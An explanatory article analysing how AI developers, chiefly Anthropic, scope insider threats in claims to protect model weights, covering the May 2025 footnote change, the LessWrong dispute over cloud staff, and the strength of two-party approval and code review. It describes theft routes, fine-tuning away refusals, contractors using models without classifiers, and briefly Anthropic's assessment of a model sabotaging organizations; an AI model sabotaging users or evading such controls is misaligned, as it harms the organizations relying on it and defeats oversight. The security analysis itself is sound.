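# Insiders in AI developers' claims to protect model weights

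## What a claim to protect model weights says, and who counts as an insider

Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that turn a general computer program into a particular AI model. Developers of the most capable models keep their weights secret and publish arguments, called weight-protection claims, that thieves are unlikely to get them. Every such claim has to address possible theft by insiders, some of whom need access to the weights to do their jobs. An insider is any employee or contractor whose job gives them legitimate access to some of the developer's systems. Developers can promise to guard against all insiders, some or none. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, narrowed its promise on May 14, 2025, so that it no longer covered theft by staff who can reach the systems that handle weights. It put the protections into force eight days later.

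### Why a stolen copy matters

Customers of a commercial model never hold its weights. They send text to the developer's computers and get text back, so the developer can put safeguards around the exchange. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate AI models that read the inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of material on weapons. It can also study the traffic afterwards. A thief who copies the weights onto other machines avoids all these safeguards. Anthropic gives this as its reason for guarding weights in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the safeguards around its model Claude Opus 4. A copy on outside machines would allow "persistent and unfettered access", including the long exchanges that Anthropic thinks a weapons project would need.

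Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and this one safeguard is part of the weights, so any copy includes it. It offers little protection, though, because anyone who has the weights can train them further. A note in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) acknowledges that further training probably makes safeguards easy to bypass or remove.

Theft is also hard to undo, because a developer cannot switch off a stolen copy of the weights. Anthropic was able to stop a lesser incident, in which nobody took weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at firms that label data for the company exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model, and used models outside their assigned work. The access lasted several weeks, and for roughly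 two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, running without the classifiers that block biological material. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed off the access the same day.

### The parts of a claim

In its February 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the dangers its models pose, Anthropic wrote that it believed most attackers would find it difficult to steal the weights of its better-protected models, "excluding sophisticated insiders and attackers with nation-state backing". A claim like this rests on an argument with five parts: an asset, a set of attackers, the controls against them, the evidence that the controls work, and a conclusion. The May 2025 report lays out these parts at length.

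The asset is the weights and nothing else. Anthropic also protects customer data and other intellectual property, but those fall outside this claim, so an employee who walked off with a training method would not refute it. The attackers come next, in what may be called the scope clause: the part of the claim that fixes whom it covers and whom it leaves out. Anthropic pairs its list of attackers with six routes they might take:

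- compromising employees' devices
- tampering with software or services the company depends on
- breaking into offices or coercing staff
- attacking cloud systems
- stretching limited access into wider access
- carrying the data out

The company added more than 100 new controls against these routes. The report describes four in some detail. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Another requires a second person to approve any request for access to the weights. A third stops unapproved software from running on company devices, and the fourth adds reviews and cryptographic signatures to changes in sensitive code.

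The evidence is the weakest part of the claim. Anthropic cites outside audits, security certificates, simulated attacks by hired testers, and the share of its employees who work on security, which is 5.2 percent, just inside the 5 to 10 percent it had expected to need. A certificate is good evidence that a company runs an orderly security program, but much weaker evidence that a determined person could not take the weights. Simulated attacks test this more directly, but Anthropic gave no results from them in the report, and it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining work. Outsiders can judge whether Anthropic has chosen sensible kinds of controls, but they largely have to trust the company about how well those controls work.

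The conclusion can apply only to what the scope clause covers. In 2025, Anthropic said it was "highly protected" against most attackers, and the 2026 sentence uses the word "difficult", but neither statement includes a probability.

### One employee, two roles

A claim to protect model weights involves employees both as possible thieves and as part of the protection, though the second role is easy to miss. For example, a hypothetical developer has two engineers, Ana and Ben, who occasionally need to work with the weights. The developer claims that no single employee could steal the weights, because every request for access needs a colleague's approval.

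When Ana asks for access on Monday, the claim's scope clause makes her a covered attacker, so the developer has to show that she would fail if she were dishonest. It does so by pointing to Ben, who would refuse her request. On Tuesday Ben asks for access and Ana approves. The argument now has as a premise that Ana is honest and attentive, because the claim relies on a control that works only if she does her part.

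This is consistent if the developer claims only to stop one dishonest employee at a time. The developer has not shown that it could stop Ana and Ben if they worked together.

Suppose the developer then removes both engineers from the scope clause and claims protection only against outside hackers. A hacker who takes over Ben's account still has to get past Ana, so the claim about outsiders depends on Ana, whose conduct the developer no longer makes any claim about. Readers can judge how much an exclusion matters by checking whether any controls depend on the excluded people.

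### Malice, coercion, hijacking, carelessness

The term "insider threat" covers more than disloyal employees. An insider may take the weights on purpose, for money, out of conviction or for a rival. An insider may also act under threat; Anthropic lists the coercion of employees among the physical attacks it considered. An attacker may also take over the account of an insider who has no part in the theft, by stealing a password with a fake login page or planting malicious software on a laptop. Other insiders make theft possible through carelessness, by losing a device or misconfiguring a cloud server. Anthropic's baseline security rules address carelessness with compulsory training for all employees and procedures for lost and stolen devices.

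These cases call for different defenses. A hardware key protects against fake login pages but doesn't stop an engineer who holds the key and intends to steal. Training helps careless people but does little for someone whose family is under threat. Requiring a second person's approval helps against more than one kind of theft, because a thief with one hijacked account and a dishonest engineer acting alone both still need someone else's consent.

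A scope clause also applies differently to hijacked accounts and coerced insiders. If a criminal gang hijacks the account of an engineer who has access to weights, the attacker is the gang, and gangs are on Anthropic's list of covered attackers. Excluding the engineer as an insider should not change that. If the gang threatens the engineer instead, a covered attacker is acting through an excluded one, and Anthropic's 2025 policy has no rule for that combination. If a government makes the threats, Anthropic clearly excludes the case, because the engineer is then a state-compromised insider.

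### Employees, contractors and suppliers' staff

Insiders also differ in whom they work for. Employees are on the developer's payroll. Contractors work for the developer under an agreement and often have accounts on its systems. Suppliers' staff work for another company, such as the cloud provider whose machines run the model or one of the labeling firms in the API key incident.

Anthropic's 2025 policy is imprecise about who counts as an insider. Its list of covered attackers includes "internal employees", and the footnote to that phrase refers to "insiders", with no mention of contractors or suppliers. The baseline rules have separate headings for "workforce" and "supply chain", which suggests that a supplier's employee is not an insider. The policy also requires Anthropic to document how models running in a partner's environment meet the same criteria, and the company's May 2025 report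 lists protection against insider threats among the controls partners must have.

The looseness led to a public dispute in November 2025, when Anthropic announced that Claude would run in Microsoft's data centers as well as Amazon's and Google's. In *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Habryka pointed out that the policy claims to protect against corporate espionage teams. He argued that such a team at a cloud provider, with an executive's backing, could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights. He concluded that Anthropic was probably in breach unless people at cloud providers counted as insiders, which he thought an extreme stretch of the word. He considered the attack unlikely, estimating a chance of about 6 percent that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

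Two people from Anthropic answered. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company extends its protections to all its cloud environments. By Habryka's account, Clinton later added that the May 2025 exclusion dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky called the scenario out of scope and cited a broad definition of "insider" from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. He later explained that he had taken a sophisticated insider to be someone with authorized access to the weights. On that reading, a data-center technician who can touch the machines but has no permission to open the weights is an attacker the policy covers. The policy refers instead to access to systems that process weights, and Karnofsky was not sure why, even after asking around.

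The number of people who count as insiders depends heavily on how the definition is read. Habryka estimated that the broad definition covered roughly 2,000 to 3,000 people, where he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access. The participants did not resolve whether a cloud provider's staff could extract the weights. Another participant cited Amazon's hardware, which is built so that no operator can read customers' data, and Habryka replied that data-center machines have a long record of failing against people with unlimited physical access. He was more convincing on the narrower question of wording, because an outsider cannot tell who is covered by a scope clause that the developer's own staff read in different ways.

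Anthropic has since used fuller language in a recommendation for the whole industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) refers to restricting "employees and contractors", up to and including the chief executive. The recommendation applies once AI can automate the work of large research teams, and Anthropic does not commit to following it unilaterally.

### The ASL-3 Security Standard

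Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first issued in September 2023, is voluntary and sets the safeguards a model requires according to its abilities. The safeguards come in tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). At ASL-2, the baseline, security should stop most opportunistic attackers. The stricter ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Version 2.2 of the policy, in force from May 14, 2025, divides the attackers as follows.

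| | Covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state groups | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams | About ten groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks on unknown software flaws |
| States | Programs that use broad, untargeted techniques | Programs that single out Anthropic, for instance through new kinds of attack or by compromising an insider |
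| Insiders | Employees with no access to systems that process weights ("basic" insiders) | People who have such access or can request it ("sophisticated" insiders), and insiders whom a state has compromised |

Anthropic says it leaves out the outside groups and states because further testing should confirm that the model would not add meaningfully to their ability to do harm. This reason ties the scope clause to what the model can do, and so to the two capability thresholds that trigger the standard.

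A model crosses the CBRN-3 threshold when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic compares this with what such people could do using the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year but no specialist knowledge. A model crosses the other threshold, AI R&D-4, when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Both thresholds require the security standard. CBRN-3 also requires a parallel standard against misuse by customers, while AI R&D-4 requires a written case that the company has dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Higher thresholds, for models that could help state weapons programs or dramatically speed up AI progress, would require defenses against theft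 by states.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new protections in May 2025, before it had proof that a model had crossed either threshold. It could no longer rule out that the model had reached CBRN-3, and it described the protections as a precaution that it might remove if the model turned out to fall short.

Anthropic staff compile a Safeguards Report, which documents the controls and argues that they meet the standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member designated to oversee the policy, then make the final decision on whether the controls do so. If they decide to go ahead, they share the decision and the report with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. They must reapprove the safeguards at least once a year. If Anthropic cannot show that the standard is met, it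 commits to restricting the model's release and the training of stronger models.

Anthropic does not need any outsider's agreement. It seeks comments from external experts and commissions a third-party review roughly once a year, but that review checks only whether the company followed its procedures. Where the text is unintentionally ambiguous, as it arguably is about the word "insider", the same two officers decide what it means.

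Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, having found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) keeps the ASL labels only for protections already in place. For later protections, the company prefers to specify what kind of argument a developer should make and which actors it should address. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer now approve Risk Reports instead of Safeguards Reports. The board and the trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. As of July 2026, Anthropic still promised in version 3.4 to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections.

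## How Anthropic's policy came to exclude staff with access to weights

Anthropic has worded its promise about insiders in three ways since September 2023. Each version is only a few lines of a long policy, but the changes have excluded whole groups of staff from the promise.

| Version and date | What Anthropic undertook to do about insiders | Insiders it expressly left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 19, 2023 | Run insider threat programs with "multi-party controls", and test for insider threats | None |
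| 2.0, October 15, 2024 | Mitigate "most insider risk" | "Highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" |
| 2.2, May 14, 2025 | Mitigate "basic insider risk" | Sophisticated insiders, and state-compromised insiders |

### 2023: controls without a scope clause for insiders

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to guard future ASL-3 models so well that "non-state attackers are unlikely to be able to steal model weights". According to a footnote, the term "non-state attackers" includes hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial espionage, and excludes about ten groups with the resources or backing of a state. An engineer who steals weights for money might count as a non-state attacker in the ordinary sense, since he isn't working for a state, but the footnote doesn't mention employees, so it doesn't confirm that Anthropic meant to include him.

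The policy instead addresses insiders in its required controls. In an appendix, Anthropic wrote that "insider threat programs should be hardened to require multi-party controls", meaning that one person could not act alone, and that the programs should encourage staff to report risks. It also called for a red team, testers who act as attackers, with continuing access to the company's designs and code, and wrote that this team "must support testing for insider threats". Staff were to handle weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them, and to know that the company monitored their actions. Even at the ASL-2 baseline, Anthropic committed to limiting access to people whose jobs required it and to setting up a program to detect insider threats.

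These promises are about methods, so Anthropic could have kept them by running a good approval system and still have lost its weights to two engineers working together. But the 2023 wording did not let it exclude the staff with the most access, whom an approval system mainly restrains.

In the first version, Anthropic also promised that states and other advanced attackers would not be able to steal ASL-3 weights "without significant expense". That promise presumably covered theft by an employee working secretly for a foreign intelligence service.

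### 2024: employees on the list, with one exception

A year later, Anthropic rewrote the policy to specify results instead of particular measures, saying it wanted to be able to adapt its safeguards as it learned more. A promise about results has to specify which attackers it covers, so version 2.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a proper scope clause. The attackers it covers include "internal employees", criminal hackers and corporate espionage teams. In a footnote to "internal employees", Anthropic promised "robust insider risk controls to mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

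This exception applied only to insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. An engineer with full access to the weights who planned to sell them to a criminal gang therefore remained a covered attacker, however skilled he was. Under the footnote's wording, a clerk of no special ability whom a foreign government had bribed was also covered. The main text suggests that the clerk was not covered, because it excludes state programs that target Anthropic through "insider compromise".

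The 2024 wording was vague in other ways. Anthropic did not explain what made an insider "highly sophisticated", and its promise to deal with "most" insider risk did not cover all of it. Still, nothing in the footnote suggested that the claim excluded employees merely because they had access to the weights.

The October 2024 rewrite left Anthropic with a broad commitment to stop its own employees from stealing weights, but much looser commitments about how. The ASL-3 security criteria no longer mentioned multi-party controls or testing for insider threats. They referred more generally to "weight access minimization and monitoring" and to independent tests by expert red teams. Anthropic moved the specific measures to a web page of "non-binding descriptions" of its plans, published the same day. It wrote there that it planned to use multi-party authorization to end standing, high-privilege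 access to weights, and to have outside testers simulate attacks by insiders.

Version 2.1 followed on March 31, 2025. Anthropic's changelog for that version covers capability thresholds and contains nothing about insiders, so the 2024 wording remained in place for seven months.

### 2025: footnote 11

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) changed a footnote about insiders but not the main text, which still lists "internal employees" among the covered attackers, as version 2.0 did. In the footnote to those words, now numbered 11, Anthropic promises to mitigate "basic insider risk" but puts the risks from "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope.

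Under the 2024 footnote, the claim excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. Since May 2025 the two conditions have been joined by "or", so either is enough. A highly sophisticated engineer who sells to a gang is now out of scope, although no state is involved. A clerk bribed by a state is also out of scope, although he has no special ability and no access to the weights.

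Anthropic also gave "sophisticated" a definition, which it had not done before. Both of its new terms depend on access to "systems that process model weights":

- Basic insider risk is "risk from an insider who does not have persistent or time-limited access".
- Sophisticated insider risk is "risk from an insider who has persistent access or can request time-limited access".

Neither definition mentions skill. Security specialists usually call an attacker sophisticated when he is capable and well equipped, and readers who skip the footnote would probably assume that meaning. Under footnote 11, an administrator with little technical skill counts as a sophisticated insider, while an expert hacker who works in marketing counts as a basic one. The claim is therefore somewhat stronger than the word "basic" suggests, since Anthropic has to be able to stop the hacker in marketing. But it is much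 weaker on access, because it excludes everyone who starts with more direct access to the weights.

The words "can request" extend the exclusion to employees who have never had access to the weights. An engineer who is allowed to ask for access is a sophisticated insider, even if her colleagues would refuse the request. The number of people excluded thus depends on how many employees the company allows to ask. If a company let every employee ask and almost always refused, this wording would exclude its entire staff.

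Anthropic had planned in October 2024 to replace standing access with temporary access granted for a particular task, which makes theft harder. But an engineer who loses her standing access and can still request temporary access remains a sophisticated insider, so the policy still excludes her. She becomes a covered attacker again only if the company stops her from requesting access at all.

Anthropic did not define "state-compromised". It also loosened the footnote's last sentence, where it had promised in 2024 to strengthen insider protections as part of its preparations for ASL-4, the next level up. The 2025 version ties the improvement only to "ongoing preparations for higher security levels".

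### Five people sorted by the definitions

Suppose a hypothetical developer adopts footnote 11 word for word. Five people work there, none of them compromised by a state. (If a state had compromised any of them, that person would be out of scope whatever their access.)

| Person | What the person can reach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Hiring software | Covered |
| Researcher | An internal API, which takes prompts and returns the model's answers | No clear answer |
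| Engineer | Nothing today, but she may request a day's access to the machines that run the model | Left out |
| Cluster administrator | Standing control of those machines | Left out |
| Contractor | Two weeks' access to those machines, which a manager requested for him | No clear answer |

A recruiter is the simple case. She has no access to the weights and cannot request it, so the developer has to be able to stop her from stealing them.

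The researcher never sees the weights. He sends a prompt to a server, which runs the model and returns text. Whether he has access to a system that processes weights depends on what "access" and "system" mean, and Anthropic defines neither term. If sending a prompt is enough, he has persistent access and the promise to protect against "internal employees" doesn't cover him. Nor does it cover any other employee who uses the company's model at work, which at an AI developer could be nearly everyone. The more sensible reading is that access means being able to log in to the server and run commands on it, which would make the researcher a basic insider. But readers have to infer that meaning, and many arrangements fall between the two, such as a tool that lets researchers examine a model's inner workings without copying it.

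Taken literally, both definitions fit the engineer. She is a basic insider because she does not have access today, and a sophisticated insider because she can request it. The reference to requests would be pointless unless it settled cases like hers, so the policy excludes her.

The policy excludes the administrator because he has persistent access to the machines, even if the developer's rules forbid him to open the files that contain the weights. His exclusion would be less certain if he ran the servers that store unused copies of the weights, because storing a file is not obviously "processing" it. On a narrow reading of that word, he would count as a basic insider even though he is well placed to copy the weights.

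The policy does not specify whether the contractor is an insider. If he is, he fits neither definition. He is not a basic insider because he has time-limited access, and he is not a sophisticated one because he has no persistent access and cannot make a request himself. If he is not an insider, he is an individual outsider, and the list of covered outsiders consists almost entirely of groups and organizations. The footnote does not make clear whether Anthropic intends to cover him.

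Better drafting could fix most of these gaps. Until then, the developer can classify the difficult cases as it likes, and outsiders cannot check the result. The policy also gives no figure for how many people it excludes. That number changes whenever the company hires an engineer or adjusts a permission, even if the policy stays the same.

### Eight days in May

Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must also publish the new text before it takes effect and record what has changed. This change is recorded on the document's last page. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic described the change as "a minor revision" to a footnote.

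Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22 and activated the ASL-3 protections with it. Its announcement described controls aimed mainly at "sophisticated non-state actors". Anthropic listed "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats" among the work still to be done. A reader who had not seen footnote 11 could easily take that to mean unusually skilled employees, but the policy's term covers any employee who can request access.

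In *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, a TechRepublic report on the launch, Crouse (2025) wrote of "tighter security measures". They were tighter than the ASL-2 baseline under which Anthropic had released its earlier models, but the requirement was looser than the ASL-3 standard as Anthropic had written it until May 13. Under the earlier footnote, Anthropic would have needed to argue on May 22 that it was highly protected against theft by its own engineers, including those who worked with the weights.

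Anthropic said it excluded these insiders because models at this level did not warrant protection against them. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected the day after the launch, accusing the company of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, 2025).

The edit was short enough to call "minor," but its effect is harder to describe that way, because the people it removed from the claim are the ones who need to defeat the fewest controls. When a critic accused Anthropic of breaking its policy six months later, both of the Anthropic employees who replied cited the May 14 change to defend the company.

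### How many people the definition covers

That critic was Habryka, in the LessWrong dispute about the cloud companies that run Claude. He gave both estimates of the size of the excluded group, 50 to 100 people on the narrow reading and 2,000 to 3,000 on the broad one, but did not show how he had reached them. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky disputed the larger figure but gave no total of his own, though he thought that more of the people who met the definition would be at Anthropic than outside it. Habryka's figures are best treated as rough guesses.

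Karnofsky and Habryka were partly counting different people. Karnofsky meant those with permission to access the weights, and Habryka meant anyone who could get at the machines. Habryka pointed out that a thief by definition acts without permission, and the wording of footnote 11 supports him because it does not mention authorization. Under the footnote as written, the cluster administrator in the example above is not a covered attacker, but on Karnofsky's reading he would be one unless he also had permission to access the weights.

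Karnofsky and Habryka also disagreed about whose staff can be insiders. Karnofsky thought it natural to group people by their access, not their employer. He argued that anyone with authorized access is hard to defend against for much the same reasons, and that a company has its own motives for keeping that group small and vetted. Habryka answered that if executives at a partner company counted as sophisticated insiders, Anthropic could, without breaching its policy, send unencrypted weights to the head of a competing firm in return for a promise not to use them. Karnofsky later replied in part that Anthropic can consider a theft a security incident even if it falls outside the ASL-3 standard. That is a reasonable point about how the company would react, but it does not address what the company has promised.

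Habryka had put the question to between 5 and 15 people, many of them with some background in cybersecurity, and reported that Karnofsky's reading differed from theirs. He also asked two AI models, Claude and Google's Gemini, and both agreed with him. These answers are weak evidence, because Habryka was a party to the argument and he chose the people and wrote the questions. He offered to bet, giving himself a 75 percent chance that a neutral judge would take his side. Karnofsky was unpersuaded, though he said he was not confident either.

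One participant looked for guidance in a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute, on securing model weights. Anthropic's policy cites the report, which refers to "insider threats (e.g., company employees)". The "e.g." implies that other people can be insiders. But almost everywhere else the report discusses insider threats, it mentions only employees.

Anthropic's defense had changed by the end of the exchange. Under Karnofsky's narrower reading, cloud staff without permission to access the weights were again among the attackers Anthropic needed to be highly protected against. His impression was that Anthropic had this protection, but he said that the judgment was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought this unlikely and still estimated that hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, had both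 the opportunity and a motive to take the weights.

The fewer people Anthropic excludes as "sophisticated insiders", the stronger its promise is and the harder it is to defend. If the term covers thousands of people, Anthropic has little to prove about them, but its promise is far smaller than most readers would suppose. If it covers a hundred, Anthropic has to show that everyone else with a way to reach the machines would fail to steal the weights.

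Habryka preferred that Anthropic add an explicit exception for the major cloud providers. Failing that, he suggested it use a word other than "insider" for the people it wanted to exclude, or at least define "insider" in the policy. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the passage. He also said that making the policy so specific was probably a mistake, because a company cannot know in advance which protections will matter most. Anthropic moved toward a less specific policy when it rewrote the document in February 2026.

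## Requiring a second person to approve access

Since May 2025, Anthropic has made no promise about employees who can request access to the systems that process weights, but it requires a second person to approve each request before access begins. Security engineers call this two-party authorization, or multi-party authorization if it takes more than two people.

### One request under Anthropic's system

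Under the system Anthropic described in May 2025, an engineer who needs to work with the weights identifies herself with a physical security key and gives a justification for the access. A second party then has to authorize it at the time of the request, so an earlier approval isn't enough. Her permission expires automatically after a limited period, which also reduces how many people have access on a given day.

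A stolen password is useless without the key. The approver can judge the request by its justification, and investigators can compare that justification with what the requester later did. The expiry limits the damage from a mistaken approval.

Anthropic stated a modest purpose for all this, "making a compromise of any one user account less likely" to expose the weights. Its *Sabotage Risk Report*, a February 2026 assessment of the danger that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage organizations that use it, describes the approver as "a second employee" and applies the rule to other sensitive resources too. Anthropic withheld some details for public safety. Neither report explains who may approve, whether the requester chooses the approver, or how often approvers refuse. Some secrecy is reasonable because a thief could use the details, but a refusal rate would be of little use to one.

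### Where the rule comes from

The best-known two-person rule protects nuclear weapons. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), at least two authorized people must be present during any task in a "no-lone zone". Both must be certified under a program that screens for reliability and know the task well enough to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". If one does something wrong, the other must act at once to stop it. Units must report a violation whenever a lone person had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if nothing happened.

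Anthropic's approver does much less than a partner in the Air Force system. The approver decides once, before the work starts, and Anthropic's description does not say the approver must watch the work or be able to follow it. The nearest Air Force equivalent is the entry controller, who decides who may enter the zone but cannot count as the partner of anyone inside.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2013) recalled in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* that the US Navy began requiring two people to handle encryption keys after John Walker, a warrant officer, sold keys to the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency (NSA) adopted a similar rule in 2013 after its contractor Edward Snowden leaked classified documents. Its director said that system administrators would need another administrator present to access or move important information, and that some 15,000 sites needed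 fixing. Schneier thought the measure "effective, if expensive". A commenter under the post doubted the comparison with nuclear weapons, because launch officers are together for a short, scripted act, while administrators would spend hours side by side on varied work and might come to trust each other too much to check.

The NSA was slow to put the rule into practice. In August 2016, the US Defense Department's Inspector General reported that the agency had only partly introduced two-person access to its data centers and machine rooms. Auditors saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. The NSA agreed with their recommendations but did not identify specific steps to make approvers follow consistent processes when granting privileged access. Defense One (2019) reported in July that a watchdog was still finding NSA data centers and equipment rooms without proper two-person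 controls. The agency had an unusually strong motive to introduce the rule fully, but had not done so after six years. A developer that announces the same rule should therefore report how much of its system the rule covers.

The civilian equivalent is a control called dual authorization, in a catalog from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* states that two authorized people must approve a privileged command before it runs, which "reduces risk related to insider threats". NIST suggests that organizations consider rotating the duty so that the same pairs do not have time to start colluding. Anthropic says its security program incorporates standards from this catalog, but it has not said whether it rotates approvers.

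In July 2023, Anthropic recommended two-party control to the whole AI industry in *Frontier Model Security*, a short post on its website. It called the practice "necessary to secure advanced AI systems" and compared it to a vault that opens only with two people's keys. Nobody would have persistent access to critical environments. Staff would ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic wanted this for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models, and thought that even small developers could manage it. It noted that major technology companies already used two-party control to defend against the most advanced attackers and to "mitigate insider risk".

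### What an approval proves

If the system works as designed, no single account is enough to reach the weights. The control relies on the assumption that collusion between two people is much less likely than misconduct by one. *Separation of Duties*, the Missouri Office of Administration's guideline for state agencies, states this assumption. It is plausible, and it makes the control worth having.

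An approval does not show that the approver examined the request, because someone who approves out of habit leaves the same record as someone who spent ten minutes checking.

A second person's approval does not show that an engineer used the access as she said she would. She may have a real task, get approval from a careful colleague who correctly finds nothing wrong with the request, and copy the weights anyway. Only controls that operate after the approval, such as monitoring and limits on outgoing data, could stop her.

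### A calculation with invented figures

Suppose someone makes a request that a careful and honest approver would refuse. Using made-up numbers, suppose also that the approver colludes with the requester with probability q = 0.001, and that an approver who is not colluding approves without scrutiny with probability r = 0.2. The request is refused only if the approver is both honest and attentive, which has probability (1 − q)(1 − r) = 0.999 × 0.8 = 0.7992. It therefore passes with probability 1 − 0.7992 = 0.2008, or about 20 percent.

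| Arrangement | Chance that a bad request passes |
|---|---|
| One approver, as above | 20.1% |
| The same, with no collusion at all | 20.0% |
| The same, with careless approvals halved (r = 0.1) | 10.1% |
| Two approvers who judge independently | 4.0% |
| Two approvers, where the second always follows the first | 20.1% |

With these figures, nearly all the risk comes from approvers' inattention. Screening out every approver who would collude would barely reduce the risk, while making approvers twice as careful would halve it. Adding an approver greatly reduces the risk if the two judge requests separately, but doesn't reduce it at all if the second trusts the first.

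Collusion is a greater risk if the requester can choose the approver. If each of 50 potential approvers has an independent 0.001 chance of being willing to collude, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5 percent. That is nearly fifty times the risk from an approver assigned at random. The 5 percent figure somewhat overstates the danger, because the requester still has to find the willing colleague, and approaching the wrong one could expose her. Choice also makes careless approval more likely, because the requester can pick a colleague who reviews requests hastily.

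The 20 percent figure also leaves out dishonest insiders who request access that their work requires. If half of all dishonest requests are of this kind, and approvers pass every one of them, the overall chance of success rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2008, or about 60 percent. On the other hand, the calculation ignores deterrence. An engineer may decide not to make a dishonest request if it carries her name and has an 80 percent chance of being refused.

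### How carefully people check

Hospitals have studied second checks closely, because they often require two nurses to verify a medicine before one of them gives it. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90 percent of the required double checks, but only about 1 percent were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behavior influenced the second nurse. These "primed" checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. They resemble the case in the last row of the table above, where a second approver adds nothing.

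In a hospital simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff performed a median of one of seven double-check items. Fewer than half checked the dosage, the item they checked most often. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study that observed and interviewed staff in children's wards, describes a required second signature that had become "performative at best". Nurses lacked the time and staff to do the second check properly, and some saw no point in rechecking a familiar dose that had been right a few days earlier.

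Some evidence favors a second check. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found that double-checking reduced the risk of missed doses by 30 percent, but it also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that two checkers make fewer errors than one. Few of the reviewed studies measured whether the checks were independent.

Nurses are looking for honest mistakes, so these results apply only loosely to theft. A thief tries to make a request look ordinary, which makes the approver's task harder. But access requests are probably rarer than doses of medicine, and an approver who knows what is at stake may take more care.

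Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, usually has to ask its user before running a command that isn't on the user's list of allowed ones. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its employees' reviews of these commands appeared weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. It thought this was probably because almost none of the commands they review are malicious, so they are not very cautious. Almost all requests for weights are presumably honest too. But employees approve commands far more casually than they would approve access to the company's most valuable files, so the result can't be used to estimate r for weights. Anthropic could measure r by sending its approvers test requests that they should refuse and counting how many they approve.

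### Changes to code

An engineer who can change the software on the machines that hold the weights can affect the weights without requesting access to them. Code review covers this route too, by requiring a colleague to approve each change before it takes effect.

In May 2025, Anthropic required additional reviews for some changes to the code repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure. It made specific teams responsible for critical parts and required a cryptographic signature on every change. A signature shows whose key signed the change but not whether the change is harmless. Claude helped review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Anthropic presented these measures as a defense against attackers who tamper with its software supply chain, but they also restrict its own engineers.

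By February 2026, people at Anthropic were reviewing most of the significant code for infrastructure and model development, but only some research code, before it entered the shared codebases. A Claude model also looked for mismatches between what a change was supposed to do and what it did, which is close to what an ideal approver would check. Where appropriate, automated tests confirmed that new code had not broken security rules, for instance by letting two machines exchange data when they shouldn't.

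Anthropic has published one indication of how closely its engineers read each other's code. In its March 2026 announcement *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the company wrote that 16 percent of its code changes received substantive review comments before it introduced a team of AI reviewers, and 54 percent did afterwards. Each engineer's code output had tripled in a year, and review had become a bottleneck. In one case the AI reviewers flagged a one-line change that would have broken the login checks on a live service. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it.

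A reviewer may read a change carefully and leave no comments, because many changes are small and correct. Anthropic was also announcing a product, so it had a commercial reason to stress the limits of human review. Still, its engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the AI findings as incorrect, which suggests that reviewers had been missing many real problems. These were accidental bugs, and deliberately hidden ones would presumably be harder to find. The AI reviewers can't approve a change, so a person still makes the final decision, now with better information.

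### Emergency access

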